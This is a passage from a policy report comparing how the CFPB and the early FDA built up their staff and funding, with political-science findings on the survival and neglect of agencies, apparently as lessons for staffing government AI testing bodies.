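- **July 2011:** It had almost 500 employees and its own benefits program.

For six months, the bureau had money but could not hire under its own authority. It relied partly on a short-lived permission to make excepted-service appointments. Dodd-Frank allowed it to waive some civil service requirements but did not give it direct-hire authority, so it still advertised many jobs on USAJOBS.

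The bureau saved time by using systems that already existed. A Treasury service center posted its jobs, rated applications and prepared lists of eligible candidates. The Treasury also handled the bureau's financial management. For data on the banks it would examine, the bureau planned to use a system from the Office of Thrift Supervision until it could build its own. Homeland Security, by contrast, took seven years to design and launch its own hiring system for cybersecurity specialists.

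A fixed deadline probably helped focus this work, but the EU AI Office also had fixed deadlines and its recruitment fell behind them. The CFPB had the money and hiring authority to act on its deadline.

### How many employees came from other agencies?

CISA began with an existing directorate's staff, but the CFPB had to persuade people to transfer. More than 1,300 employees at six agencies expressed interest. By June 30, 2011, the bureau had made 349 transfer offers, of which 172 had been accepted and others were still being considered. About 232 employees transferred during fiscal 2011, according to HousingWire.

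Those 232 people made up 35 percent of the staff at the end of that year. The bureau had grown by 605 employees from 58, so transfers accounted for about 38 percent of the increase and new hires for about 62 percent. This estimate excludes the few people who may have left.

Over the next two years the bureau added another 672 people. The transfer agreements ran only until October 2011, so nearly all of these were new hires. Transfers accounted for about 18 percent of the bureau's growth over the three years. They mattered most at the beginning, because they brought in experienced bank examiners just as the bureau took over examinations.

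Many of the new hires had also worked in government. HousingWire reported that 33 percent of the workforce came from other federal agencies, 19 percent from federal financial regulators and 7 percent from the Federal Reserve. These shares would come to about 600 of the 1,014 employees in November 2012. Even if all 232 transferees were still at the bureau, more than 350 others had moved from federal jobs by applying for a vacancy.

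An AI testing body would find this hard to copy. Federal agencies already employed many people who could examine a bank, but they employ few who can evaluate an advanced AI model.

### Pay matched to the Federal Reserve's

Dodd-Frank required the bureau to offer pay and benefits comparable to those of the Federal Reserve Board, so the bureau was not bound by the General Schedule pay ceiling. It introduced an interim pay system in February 2011 and replaced it in May with nine pay bands. Employees who transferred from other agencies could keep their old benefits for a year.

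The bureau spent about $167,000 per person on pay and benefits in fiscal 2013, assuming its average staff was midway between the totals at the start and end of the year. It could offer recruitment and relocation payments on top of salary, and it had permission to rehire retired officials for key jobs without the usual reduction in their salaries.

Several thousand people from outside the transferring agencies applied to the bureau, but the effect of pay is hard to separate from other causes. Unemployment was about 9 percent in 2011, and the bureau had a prominent new mission. Higher pay probably helped most in recruiting experienced regulators and lawyers who already had secure jobs.

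### What was still missing in July 2011

Six days before the bureau took over its powers, the Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General published a joint review of its preparations. *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011) found that the bureau had identified its critical tasks, made appropriate plans and kept other regulators informed. The inspectors warned that success would depend on how well the bureau carried out its plans.

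Senior hiring lagged behind overall hiring. In mid-June the bureau had filled four of its six associate director posts and 19 of 35 assistant director posts. It had a regional director for San Francisco but was still looking for people to lead its Washington, Chicago and New York offices. It also hadn't finished its examination handbook or overall strategic plan. GAO later gave the bureau a clean audit for fiscal 2011, so its finances were less of a concern.

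The most serious gap was the lack of a Senate-confirmed director. Without one, the Treasury secretary could use the powers the bureau had inherited, including the power to examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets. But the secretary could not use most of its new powers, which covered unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, new disclosure rules, and the supervision of payday lenders and other nonbank companies.

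The bureau therefore had money and almost 500 employees but could not do an important part of its job. It could begin to use its full powers only when President Obama appointed Richard Cordray as director during a Senate recess in January 2012, almost 18 months after the bureau's creation. The Senate confirmed Cordray in July 2013.

### A lower cap and no requests for money

President Trump dismissed the bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, in early 2025 and made his budget director, Russell Vought, acting director. Dodd-Frank had allowed a president to remove the director only for cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020.

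Chopra had already drawn $494 million for the first half of fiscal 2025. Vought requested nothing more that year, arguing that the bureau's reserves were "excessive." *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, shows that the reserves fell from $350 million in April 2025 to $115 million at the end of September. Mick Mulvaney, an earlier acting director, had also requested nothing, but for only one quarter of fiscal 2018.

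In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses to 6.5 percent. After the adjustment for employment costs, the limit for fiscal 2025 fell from $823 million to $446 million. Pay and benefits had cost roughly $470 million in 2024, so the new cap would not have covered the bureau's payroll.

Later that year the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not legally request any money. Dodd-Frank directs the Federal Reserve to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings." The department interpreted this as profit, and the Federal Reserve had been running at a loss. The bureau's staff union argued that the phrase meant everything the Federal Reserve takes in, before expenses. Under Chopra, the transfers had continued despite the losses.

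The Justice Department's interpretation would have made the bureau's budget depend on whether the central bank made a profit, which is unrelated to how much consumer protection costs. Vought planned to ask Congress for an appropriation instead, but Congress might not provide one. The bureau expected its reserves to run out in early 2026.

A federal court in Washington, D.C., ordered Vought to request money. The bureau then asked for $145 million for the second quarter of fiscal 2026 and $75.8 million for the third. In September 2026 a judge in Oregon ruled for a group of states that had also sued. The judge held that refusing to request funds was unlawful and violated the separation of powers, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Minnesota was one of the winning parties, but *Another judge rejects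 Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) also reported that the judge had found the halt unlawful and unconstitutional. Berry added that two other judges had issued similar decisions.

By then the administration had suspended the policy, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. The rulings kept the bureau open but did not affect the lower cap, which Congress had set by law.

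### Layoffs blocked, but staff still leaving

The administration's first layoff plan would have cut the bureau from about 1,700 employees to 207. A district court blocked it in March 2025. A year later the Justice Department submitted a new plan that would keep 556 people. On June 19, 2026, an appeals court refused to let the administration carry it out immediately, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

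News reports described the new plan differently because they used different baselines. Reuters said it would cut about two-thirds of the workforce, which is right relative to the roughly 1,700 employees of early 2025. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* said it would lay off around half of the remaining staff. The bureau had 1,174 employees in March 2026, so keeping 556 would cut staff by 53 percent.

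Employees left without waiting for the courts to decide. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, found that 679 people retired or otherwise left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. That was almost 40 percent of the staff, and a little over 1,000 people remained. During the same period, the bureau reduced employee benefits and closed its regional offices. Managers planned to make everyone work from headquarters, although that plan is on hold. Some people might have left anyway, but these changes gave employees reasons to leave even with layoffs banned.

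The bureau's work shrank even more than its staff. It closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases because they did not fit its new priorities. It has since started one enforcement case, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year. The bureau told GAO that the changes would reduce the regulatory burden and respect the limits of its legal authority. The changes were a choice about what the remaining staff should do. About 1,000 people could have done much more, since the bureau had only 970 in September 2012, when it was still expanding.

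In June, Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the bureau, as its director, and he may make the next decisions. The administration has paused its layoff plans so that he can consider them, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee approved his nomination 13 to 11 in September. In early December the full Senate had still not confirmed him, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was urging it to do so in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026). Mark Paoletta has been acting director since Vought's term ended in August.

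### Does independent funding weaken democratic control?

Critics have objected to the bureau's funding since it began. Congress usually reviews an agency's work every year and can reduce its money or attach conditions to it, but the bureau's director does not have to justify a budget to the appropriations committees. Most other financial regulators also raise money outside this annual process, but they generally collect it from the companies they supervise or from insurance premiums and investments.

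A payday lenders' trade group raised this objection at the Supreme Court, arguing that the arrangement violated Congress's constitutional power over spending. In May 2024 the court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the majority relied on the Constitution's text, history and past congressional practice to conclude that the funding was a valid appropriation even though Congress did not vote on it each year. The two dissenters thought this left Congress with too little control over public money.

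The ruling settled whether the arrangement was legal but left open whether it was wise. Some members of Congress called the ruling a setback and demanded a new law. Supporters of the arrangement can reply that elected officials set the cap, the Senate confirms the director and GAO audits the accounts. Congress also showed in 2025 that it could reduce the bureau's funding.

Either chamber of Congress can deny new money to an agency that relies on appropriations by not acting, whereas the CFPB could keep drawing money unless both chambers agreed to stop it. This protected the bureau during its buildout. The House has passed bills to bring it into the appropriations process, but none has become law. The bureau also did not have to stop hiring during continuing resolutions or government shutdowns.

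The objection is stronger for everyday oversight. The director is supposed to testify to Congress twice a year, but Vought did not do so until July 2026, about 17 months after he took over (Williams, 2026, *CFPB's Vought testifies for the first time before leaving*). The bureau also left GAO's questions about its supervision priorities unanswered. Appropriators could have made some of its funding conditional on answers.

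Independence from appropriators also gave more influence to the director, and therefore to the president, who can dismiss the director. A director who wanted a smaller bureau could ask for less money. The bureau's spending fell by nearly 20 percent between fiscal 2017 and 2019, then rose by about 40 percent by 2023 as its leadership changed.

Congress could have required the Federal Reserve to transfer a fixed sum every quarter, even if the bureau didn't request it. The bureau would then have had money in 2026 without a court order. But a director could still have left the money unspent, closed examinations and declined to replace staff who resigned.

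## The early US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Congress gave its predecessor power over food and drugs in 1906 and added safety reviews of new medicines in 1938. Yet in 1960 the agency had only about a dozen doctors, several of them part-time, to review applications for new drugs. Its drug reviewers did not get steady money for growth until 1992, when drug companies began paying for reviews. By comparison, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) hired more than 1,200 people in three years.

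### Enforcing the 1906 law

Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills over more than 25 years before President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on June 30, 1906. The act banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded products and let the government seize them. It took effect on January 1, 1907, and the Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry enforced it.

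Like CISA, the Bureau already had staff when it got its new role. It had started in 1862 with four or five men. *The Federal Bureau of Chemistry*, an undated USDA Bureau of Chemistry pamphlet from the years when the Bureau enforced the act, reports a staff of more than 300 chemists, bacteriologists, microscopists, engineers and inspectors. The Bureau's annual appropriation of over $1.25 million also paid for research and for enforcing a law on tea.

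The Bureau had prepared before the law took effect. Its chief, Harvey Wiley, recalled in *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law* that the Bureau had tested preservatives and colorings on healthy young men and obtained authority from Congress to write food standards.

Drugs got less attention than food. Wiley thought bad food did more harm, according to *The Formation and Early Work of the Drug Laboratory* (Apothecary's Cabinet, 2005). The science was also lacking, and more inspectors would not have solved that problem. Woodcock and Junod explain in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* that chemists in 1906 could not work out what was in most patent medicines unless an investigator had seen the formula.

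The early results were still good. The U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1956), then the FDA's parent department, cited an observer who thought the first five years had done more to correct the abuses the law targeted than any later period. That judgment comes from an anniversary account, but it is plausible because crude fraud is the easiest kind to find. Manufacturers also formed associations and pooled money to hire technicians to help them comply, so the Bureau did not have to supply all the expertise itself.

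### Approval after 60 days of silence

Under the 1906 law, a company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 109 people. The FDA sent almost all its field staff to track down what was left, according to the FDA's *George P. Larrick*.

Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to file an application with evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. From 1938 to 1962, the agency could block new drugs but did not formally approve them.

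Approval by default protects companies from an agency that ignores their applications, but it makes the number of reviewers critical. Suppose the reviewers can properly examine 40 applications every 60 days and companies file 50. The other ten drugs then go on sale with little or no examination. If companies have to wait for a decision instead, the unexamined applications form a queue that grows to about 60 within a year. Patients may then wait for useful drugs, but no drug goes on sale without a review.

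Whether drugs can be sold without review also affects who complains about a staff shortage. Companies whose drugs go on sale unexamined have no reason to ask Congress for more reviewers, and patients may never learn that the drugs weren't examined. When drugs have to wait for review, companies lose sales, so they have a motive to press for faster reviews.

The FDA could stop the clock on a review by telling the company that its application was incomplete and listing what was missing. Frances Kelsey, who became a reviewer in 1960, recalled in an FDA oral history that on the 59th day someone checked that a letter had gone out if reviewers had concerns. She understood that the agency had once missed a deadline and let a drug through. But reviewers had to give specific reasons, so they still needed time to read the application. Hurried reviews were probably a more common danger than missed deadlines.

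American and British AI developers can release a model before government testers have finished with it. This works like approval by default, except that the testers aren't guaranteed even 60 days to test.

### The same enforcement staff as in 1940

The 1938 act also brought cosmetics and medical devices under federal control and provided for official food standards. Later amendments required the FDA to certify batches of insulin and several antibiotics. By 1956, drugs introduced since the act accounted for 90 percent of doctors' prescriptions, according to the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare.

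The agency's staff did not keep pace. It had 230 inspectors and 300 laboratory scientists in 1952, according to *Charles Crawford*, the FDA's profile of its commissioner at the time. Congress then cut the agency's appropriation from $5.65 million to $5 million for 1953, and about 100 people lost their jobs. In 1954 the enforcement staff was the same size as in 1940. Money was so short in the early 1950s that inspectors had to hand in used pens to get new ones.

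Crawford suggested in September 1953 that an outside committee compare the agency's resources with what consumers needed from it. He had left office by the time the Citizens Advisory Committee first met, in February 1955 according to an FDA centennial timeline. The committee made about 100 recommendations and concluded that the agency had "insufficient funds, staff, and facilities" to protect public health. It called for the FDA to grow three- to fourfold within five to ten years, starting with an increase of 10 to 20 percent in the first year.

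Congress provided about $1 million more for fiscal 1957, enough to raise the staff from 872 to 1,017. That 17 percent increase was within the range the committee had recommended for the first year. Many of the committee's other recommendations had to wait for money. Fiscal 1957 began in July 1956, so the first extra funding came almost three years after Crawford's suggestion.

| Date | Staff | Annual appropriation |
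|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Under 1,000 | About $5 million |
| Fiscal 1956 | 872 | Not given |
| Fiscal 1957 | 1,017 planned | About $1 million more than in 1956 |
| 1965 | Almost 4,000 | Over $50 million |

Even after this first increase, the agency had only about 250 inspectors for the whole country in June 1956, according to its medical director, Holland, in *Drugs and Medical Devices*. *Time* put the value of the products the FDA oversaw at more than $60 billion a year, or about $240 million for each inspector.

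By 1965 the agency had met the committee's growth target. The committee's report gave Congress a plan to fund, and the new commissioner, George Larrick, was a friend of John Fogarty, who chaired the House subcommittee that set the FDA's budget. The thalidomide scandal of 1962 and the law that followed probably helped too.

The agency spent much of the money on buildings. It opened modern laboratories in most of its field districts and built a $25 million headquarters laboratory. The laboratories helped it test products already on sale, but it needed doctors to judge new drug applications.

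### Ten reviewers and thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative, had been on sale in Europe since about 1957. In September 1960, Merrell, a company in Cincinnati, applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a newcomer.

Kelsey recalled 12 or 13 medical officers reviewing new drugs when she arrived, some of them half-time. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts seven full-time and four part-time reviewers. By either count, the country had the equivalent of roughly ten full-time doctors for this work.

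The FDA had trouble finding more doctors. It paid much less than they could earn elsewhere, and many disliked desk work. The agency relied partly on young doctors who were starting a practice in Washington and could spare half a day. Drug companies hired others away. In her memoir, Kelsey described many of the reviewers as sympathetic to the industry, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Three people reviewed each application: a chemist, a pharmacologist who assessed the animal tests, and a medical officer who assessed the tests on people. They belonged to separate parts of the agency, and the pharmacologists were in another building. Any one of the three could hold up a drug.

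All three found problems with thalidomide. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, because animals that absorbed little of it could seem to tolerate large doses. Kelsey found that many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies.

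Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that Kelsey would have had to prove the drug unsafe to reject it outright. She had no data that could prove this. But she could declare the application incomplete and ask for better evidence. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found it inadequate, and the company tried again.

In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. The issue, dated December 31, had reached the FDA about a month late. Companies selling the drug in Europe already knew about this side effect, but the FDA didn't because it had no good way of collecting such information from abroad.

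Kelsey asked Merrell to contact the doctors who had tested the drug. She also asked whether a drug that damaged adults' nerves might harm a fetus. Merrell was unwilling to study this but offered to put a warning on the label. Kelsey could not order the study, but she could keep the application open until she had evidence of safety.

On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that thalidomide's German manufacturer was withdrawing it because of a possible link to birth defects. The drug had injured thousands of children in other countries. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, 18 months after filing it.

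This was a success for a very small staff, but it depended on luck, so it is poor evidence that ten reviewers were enough. Kelsey said she was not swamped with work at first. She had become aware of drugs' effects on fetuses during wartime malaria research, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. A part-time reviewer with more applications might have accepted the European record and a warning label.

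The FDA also knew little about thalidomide's use in American trials. Merrell had given the agency a list of 30 or 40 doctors who were testing the drug, but more than 1,000 had received it. The company had told some of them that approval was close and that they did not need to keep many records.

The agency asked for the full list of doctors in April 1962, and its staff then had to visit them one by one. They found about 17 affected children born in the United States. In about half of these cases, the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey thought there were probably not many more, but records were poor and nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended early. Companies did not yet have to tell the FDA before testing a drug on people, so more reviewers alone would not have prevented these injuries.

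### More power and more work after 1962

Congress had been arguing about drug law for years when the thalidomide story reached the newspapers in the summer of 1962. It then quickly and unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using what the law called "adequate and well controlled" studies, according to Global Health NOW. They also had to report serious side effects after a drug went on sale, and doctors had to get patients' consent before giving them an experimental drug.

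The law also ended approval by default, so a company had to wait until the FDA approved its drug, however long that took. Regulations issued in 1963 required companies to send the agency chemical data, animal test results and a plan for the trials before testing a drug on people.

These rules closed the gaps that thalidomide had exposed, but they gave reviewers far more to read. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about the size of a city telephone book. Kelsey later put the size of a typical application at 150 to 200 volumes or more.

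The FDA also had to decide whether thousands of older drugs worked, because it had let them onto the market on evidence of safety alone. It did not have enough specialists to do this itself. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of outside experts assessed about 4,000 drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962.

Outside scientists could judge the evidence without becoming government employees, and the EU AI Office hopes to use its scientific panel in the same way. But the FDA still had to turn the scientists' findings into legal decisions and defend them against the drugs' manufacturers. Woodcock and Junod credit this program and a separate review of nonprescription medicines with removing many ineffective drugs and ingredients.

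### A reputation for caution

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's influence depends heavily on its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and drug companies. An agency that these groups regard as expert and protective can more easily win new powers and get companies to obey. The thalidomide case gave the FDA an unusually strong reputation of this kind, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August 1962.

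This reputation encouraged caution. Woodcock and Junod describe a belief within the agency that it earned praise only for taking its time. The victims of a harmful drug that the FDA had approved were visible, but few people could tell which patients would have lived if it had approved a useful drug sooner. By the 1970s and 1980s, critics were complaining of a "drug lag" between the United States and other countries. AIDS activists made the harm from delay visible by carrying tombstones outside FDA headquarters.

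Reputation explains only part of the agency's growth. Congress had begun to expand it in 1956, four years before Kelsey arrived, and she joined after the head of drug review told her the FDA was expanding. Some senators kept criticizing its management even as they gave it more power. Still, the public could learn what Kelsey had done. AI testers whose findings stay secret will find it harder to build similar public support.

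### Why the FDA resisted fees

The White House budget office first proposed charging drug companies for reviews in the 1950s. The FDA objected for about 30 years, arguing that its work was meant to benefit the public and that companies would pass the cost on to patients. The agency also expected that fees would make it dependent on the industry. Drug companies opposed the fees too.

The early fee proposals would not have helped the FDA much. Under a 1959 policy, any fees would have gone to the Treasury. In the 1960s the budget office considered cutting the FDA's appropriation by about a third and leaving the agency to recover the money from companies.

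From 1985, the Reagan and then the Bush administrations included fees in the FDA's budget and asked Congress for that much less. Each year Congress rejected the fees and restored the money, sometimes so late that the agency warned employees of possible layoffs. By fiscal 1993 the proposed fees had reached $200 million, out of a total of $971 million.

Meanwhile, reviews slowed. The FDA blamed its limited ability to hire and support reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Poor management also contributed. A division might start an application and set it aside for months while it waited for another group. Companies submitted unfinished applications to get a place in the queue, sometimes with blank pages for results they did not yet have.

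### The 1992 bargain

Gerald Mossinghoff, who led the drug companies' trade association, had previously run the US Patent Office, which paid its costs from application fees. He concluded that a poorly funded FDA was hurting the industry. His association agreed to support fees on four conditions:

- The fees had to add to the FDA's existing appropriation.
- The agency could spend them only on reviewing drugs and biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms.
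- They had to be reasonable.
- Congress and the FDA had to commit themselves to long-term improvement of the review process.

President George H. W. Bush signed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act on October 29, 1992. It split the cost roughly equally among three fees: one for each application, an annual one for each product on the market and one for each manufacturing site. The last two gave the agency some income even when few companies applied. By 2001 the application fee was $309,000.

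In return, the FDA promised to clear its backlog and to act within six months on applications for drugs that offered a significant medical advance, and within 12 months on others. It could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, so the companies were paying for a prompt decision rather than for approval.

The agency negotiated the early targets carefully. It knew it would need time to find offices and train people, so it set a first-year goal that it had already met the year before. It also refused to hold individual reviewers responsible for missed deadlines.

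Companies accepted the bargain because they could not sell a drug until the FDA had approved it. Getting approval even one month earlier saved them more than the fee. The 1962 law created this incentive when it ended approval by default. AI developers need no such approval, so a better-staffed testing body would not help them release models sooner. They have less reason to volunteer to pay a fee, although a government could impose one, as the EU did on large online platforms.

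### Faster reviews and more staff

The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14.8 months in 1997, according to Woodcock and Junod. The drug review staff grew from 1,277 full-time equivalents in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004, according to the FDA white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*.

Hiring more staff was only part of the reason approvals got faster. Woodcock and Junod attribute the early gains to better management and a doubling of the review staff, but the white paper shows that the staff took 12 years to nearly double. If the growth was steady, staff would have risen by about 40 percent by 1997. The FDA had also appointed project managers to track each application and bought desktop computers, after one of its drug offices had only two for 66 people in 1989.

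Review times may also have fallen partly because the FDA started counting later. Companies now had to submit complete applications, so they did more of the work before the count began. Patients would not have gained from that part of the reduction.

Fees did not solve every hiring problem. New reviewers needed about two years to become productive, and the FDA complained that drug companies then hired away the best of them at twice the pay. Hiring also still depended on the federal budget process. An FDA report on fiscal 2002 explains that continuing resolutions delayed the hiring of extra reviewers the following year, even though Congress had already renewed the fees.

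The program has kept growing. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected a net $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees, according to its financial report for that year. Fees and appropriations together paid for 5,153 full-time equivalents in drug review, about four times as many as in 1992.

### What the condition on appropriations protected

The law required fee money to be "in addition to" what the government already spent on drug approvals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. Without this condition, Congress could have cut the FDA's appropriation by a dollar for every dollar of fees, leaving the agency with no more reviewers than before.

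The condition protected drug review better than the rest of the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration* (2008), the number of staff across the whole FDA paid from appropriations grew by less than 1 percent between fiscal 1980 and 2006, while the number paid from other sources, mostly fees, increased almost fourfold.

To meet its commitments on drug review, the FDA left jobs in other areas unfilled, and research, inspections and training lost resources. Congress could therefore keep the basic promise while this other work suffered. A fee that paid only for testing AI models could similarly leave an evaluation body with too few resources for work on standards or research into new tests.

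### Did fees make the FDA dependent on drug companies?

Fees from drug companies provided 42.5 percent of the FDA's budget for human drugs in fiscal 2006 and 52 percent in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* and Woodcock and Junod. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the companies that pay. If a renewal failed, the FDA could lose the money for thousands of jobs, which gives the industry influence even if no company can buy a particular decision.

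Critics also blamed the fees for unsafe drugs. Posicor, a blood pressure medicine, left the market in 1998 after less than a year because of dangerous interactions with other drugs. Later, FDA employees alleged that managers had ignored their concerns about the antibiotic Ketek. But the FDA had also approved drugs that proved dangerous before the fees began, such as the allergy medicine Seldane in 1985. A few withdrawals cannot show whether the fees made reviewers less careful.

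There is better evidence that the deadlines put staff under pressure. By 2002 reviewers were skipping training to meet them and had too little time to write guidance for companies. The deadlines came from the same negotiations as the fees, but Congress could have imposed them even if it had funded the agency entirely itself.

Public funding had not kept the FDA independent of the industry either. Before Kelsey arrived, drug company representatives often took reviewers to lunch at expensive restaurants. Henry Welch, who ran the FDA's antibiotics division, had accepted nearly $250,000 for editing private journals that promoted drugs in his field. Low pay and the prospect of a job with a drug company could influence reviewers even if no company paid them.

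In 2007 a former commissioner, Frank Young, asked a panel of other former commissioners whether they would prefer fees or an appropriation of the same size. All chose the appropriation, including David Kessler, who had negotiated the original fees. Congress had never offered them that choice, and for most of the agency's history the alternative to fees was a smaller staff. In the five years after Congress renewed the fees in 1997, it gave the FDA new duties but kept the agency's appropriation at the 1997 level.

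## Studies across many agencies, and alternatives to government staff

The FDA waited decades for enough drug reviewers, while the CFPB hired more than 1,200 people in three years. The two agencies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why. Political scientists have looked for patterns across hundreds of agencies, but they usually measure how long agencies survive or how highly officials rate them, so their findings bear on staffing only indirectly.

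### Do opponents design agencies to fail?

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." This is the main claim of his chapter, as quoted in student notes, Wikisum's *Moe*.

Moe argues that an agency's supporters rarely have the votes in Congress to create it alone, so they have to bargain. Opponents who cannot stop the agency ask for features that will hold it back, such as divided authority or slow procedures. Supporters also add detailed rules, because they may lose the next election and want to stop a future president from redirecting the agency. Those rules make it harder for the agency's managers to adapt.

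Moe based this on three regulators, which oversee product safety, workplace safety and pollution. Businesses had strong reasons to resist all three. Sabotage is most likely in such cases, so they are poor evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

The CFPB's history supports only part of the argument. Its supporters protected it from future opponents by funding it through the Federal Reserve and limiting the president's power to dismiss its director. But these protections did not make it slow or rigid at first, and the funding helped it grow quickly.

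Moe's theory fits the AI testing bodies less well. Ministers and officials set up the UK AI Security Institute and the US center without legislation, so they didn't have to bargain with opponents over a founding law. Legislative sabotage therefore cannot explain why the British institute had about 250 employees within two years, while the US center's budget has probably never supported more than a few dozen.

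### Why presidents neglect agencies

Neglect is a simpler explanation for the US center's size. In *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State*, Bednar and Lewis (2023) argue that presidents gain more from announcing policies than from managing the agencies that carry them out. Voters notice a new program but rarely reward a president for preventing a failure. Better management may also take so long to produce results that the next president gets the credit. The Obama administration, for example, put more effort into passing its health insurance law than into preparing the health department to run the new insurance marketplaces, whose launch went badly.

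To test this idea, Bednar and Lewis measured how long four presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden, took to nominate people for 4,491 vacant posts that required Senate confirmation. The average was well over a year. At any given time, a post focused on policy, law or relations with Congress was about 58 percent more likely to get its first nominee than an otherwise similar post. A post focused on management, money or personnel was about 35 percent less likely.

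Presidents also filled posts sooner in agencies that handled their priorities, but this difference nearly disappeared when the analysis compared posts within the same department. Nomination speed is only a rough measure of a president's interest, and the study cannot rule out that good managers are simply harder to find.

The US center's history fits the theory well. The White House gave it a long list of tasks in 2025 while its appropriation stayed flat. But the administration asked Congress for much more funding the following year, so neglect does not explain everything.

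Researchers could test such explanations better with a measure of capacity itself. *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) criticizes scholars for assuming, without much testing, that agencies have the capacity to do what presidents want. *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* (Bednar, 2023) uses more than 190 million personnel records to estimate yearly capacity scores for 261 agencies. Researchers could use these scores to test whether capacity falls under an unfriendly president, but the scores end two years before the first AI testing bodies began.

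### Which agencies survive

Government agencies often close, though many people assume they last forever. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 251 of 426 US agencies that began between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period. The article gives this as 62 percent, but it is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The work usually continued because the government moved it to another agency.

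Lewis used a statistical model to estimate the risk that an agency still open in a given year would close that year. That risk was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Agencies based on statute were about half as likely to close as those based on executive action.

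About 4 percent of the agencies in the study closed in an average year. A 67 percent increase would raise a typical agency's risk of closing to between 6 and 7 percent, so even an agency with a hostile president would probably survive the year. The effect of a hostile majority in the House was much less certain, although Greasley and Hanretty (2016) emphasize it in their summary of American research.

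The result for presidents is the best evidence here of a causal effect. Small agencies seldom affect the outcome of elections, so an agency's troubles are unlikely to have caused the change of president. The result for statutes is weaker evidence, because Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency that already has strong support, and that support could keep the agency in existence even without the law.

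In 2025 the US center had all three risk factors. It depended on an executive decision from the Biden years, a Republican had become president, and his party controlled Congress. The center survived under a new name, and Lewis would not have counted the renaming as a closure. However, his data leave out offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, so his estimates may not apply to a center with a few dozen staff.

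Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested whether the protections Moe described make agencies last. He studied 416 agencies from the same period. A basis in statute went with a chance of lasting 50 years that was 20 to 30 percentage points higher. Other features also went with longer lives:

| Feature | Chance of lasting 50 years with it | Chance without it |
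|---|---|---|
| Exemption from White House budget review | Almost 60% | 20% |
| Regulatory role | 48% | 25% |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 35% | 25% |

Lewis controlled for an agency's type of work and for whether different parties held Congress and the White House when it was created. He could not measure how much support each agency had from the groups it served, so differences in that support may explain part of the pattern.

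These results support Moe's view that protective features last, but they don't test his claim that opponents build in weakness. An agency can also survive without being able to do its job. CISA and the CFPB are both established by statute, yet each lost about a third or more of its staff after January 2025.

Good performance may not protect an agency either. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers often closed agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat less likely to close. In the United States, tight budgets do not seem to be the main danger. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) predicts that the risk of closure is lowest when deficits are high.

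### Vacant leadership posts

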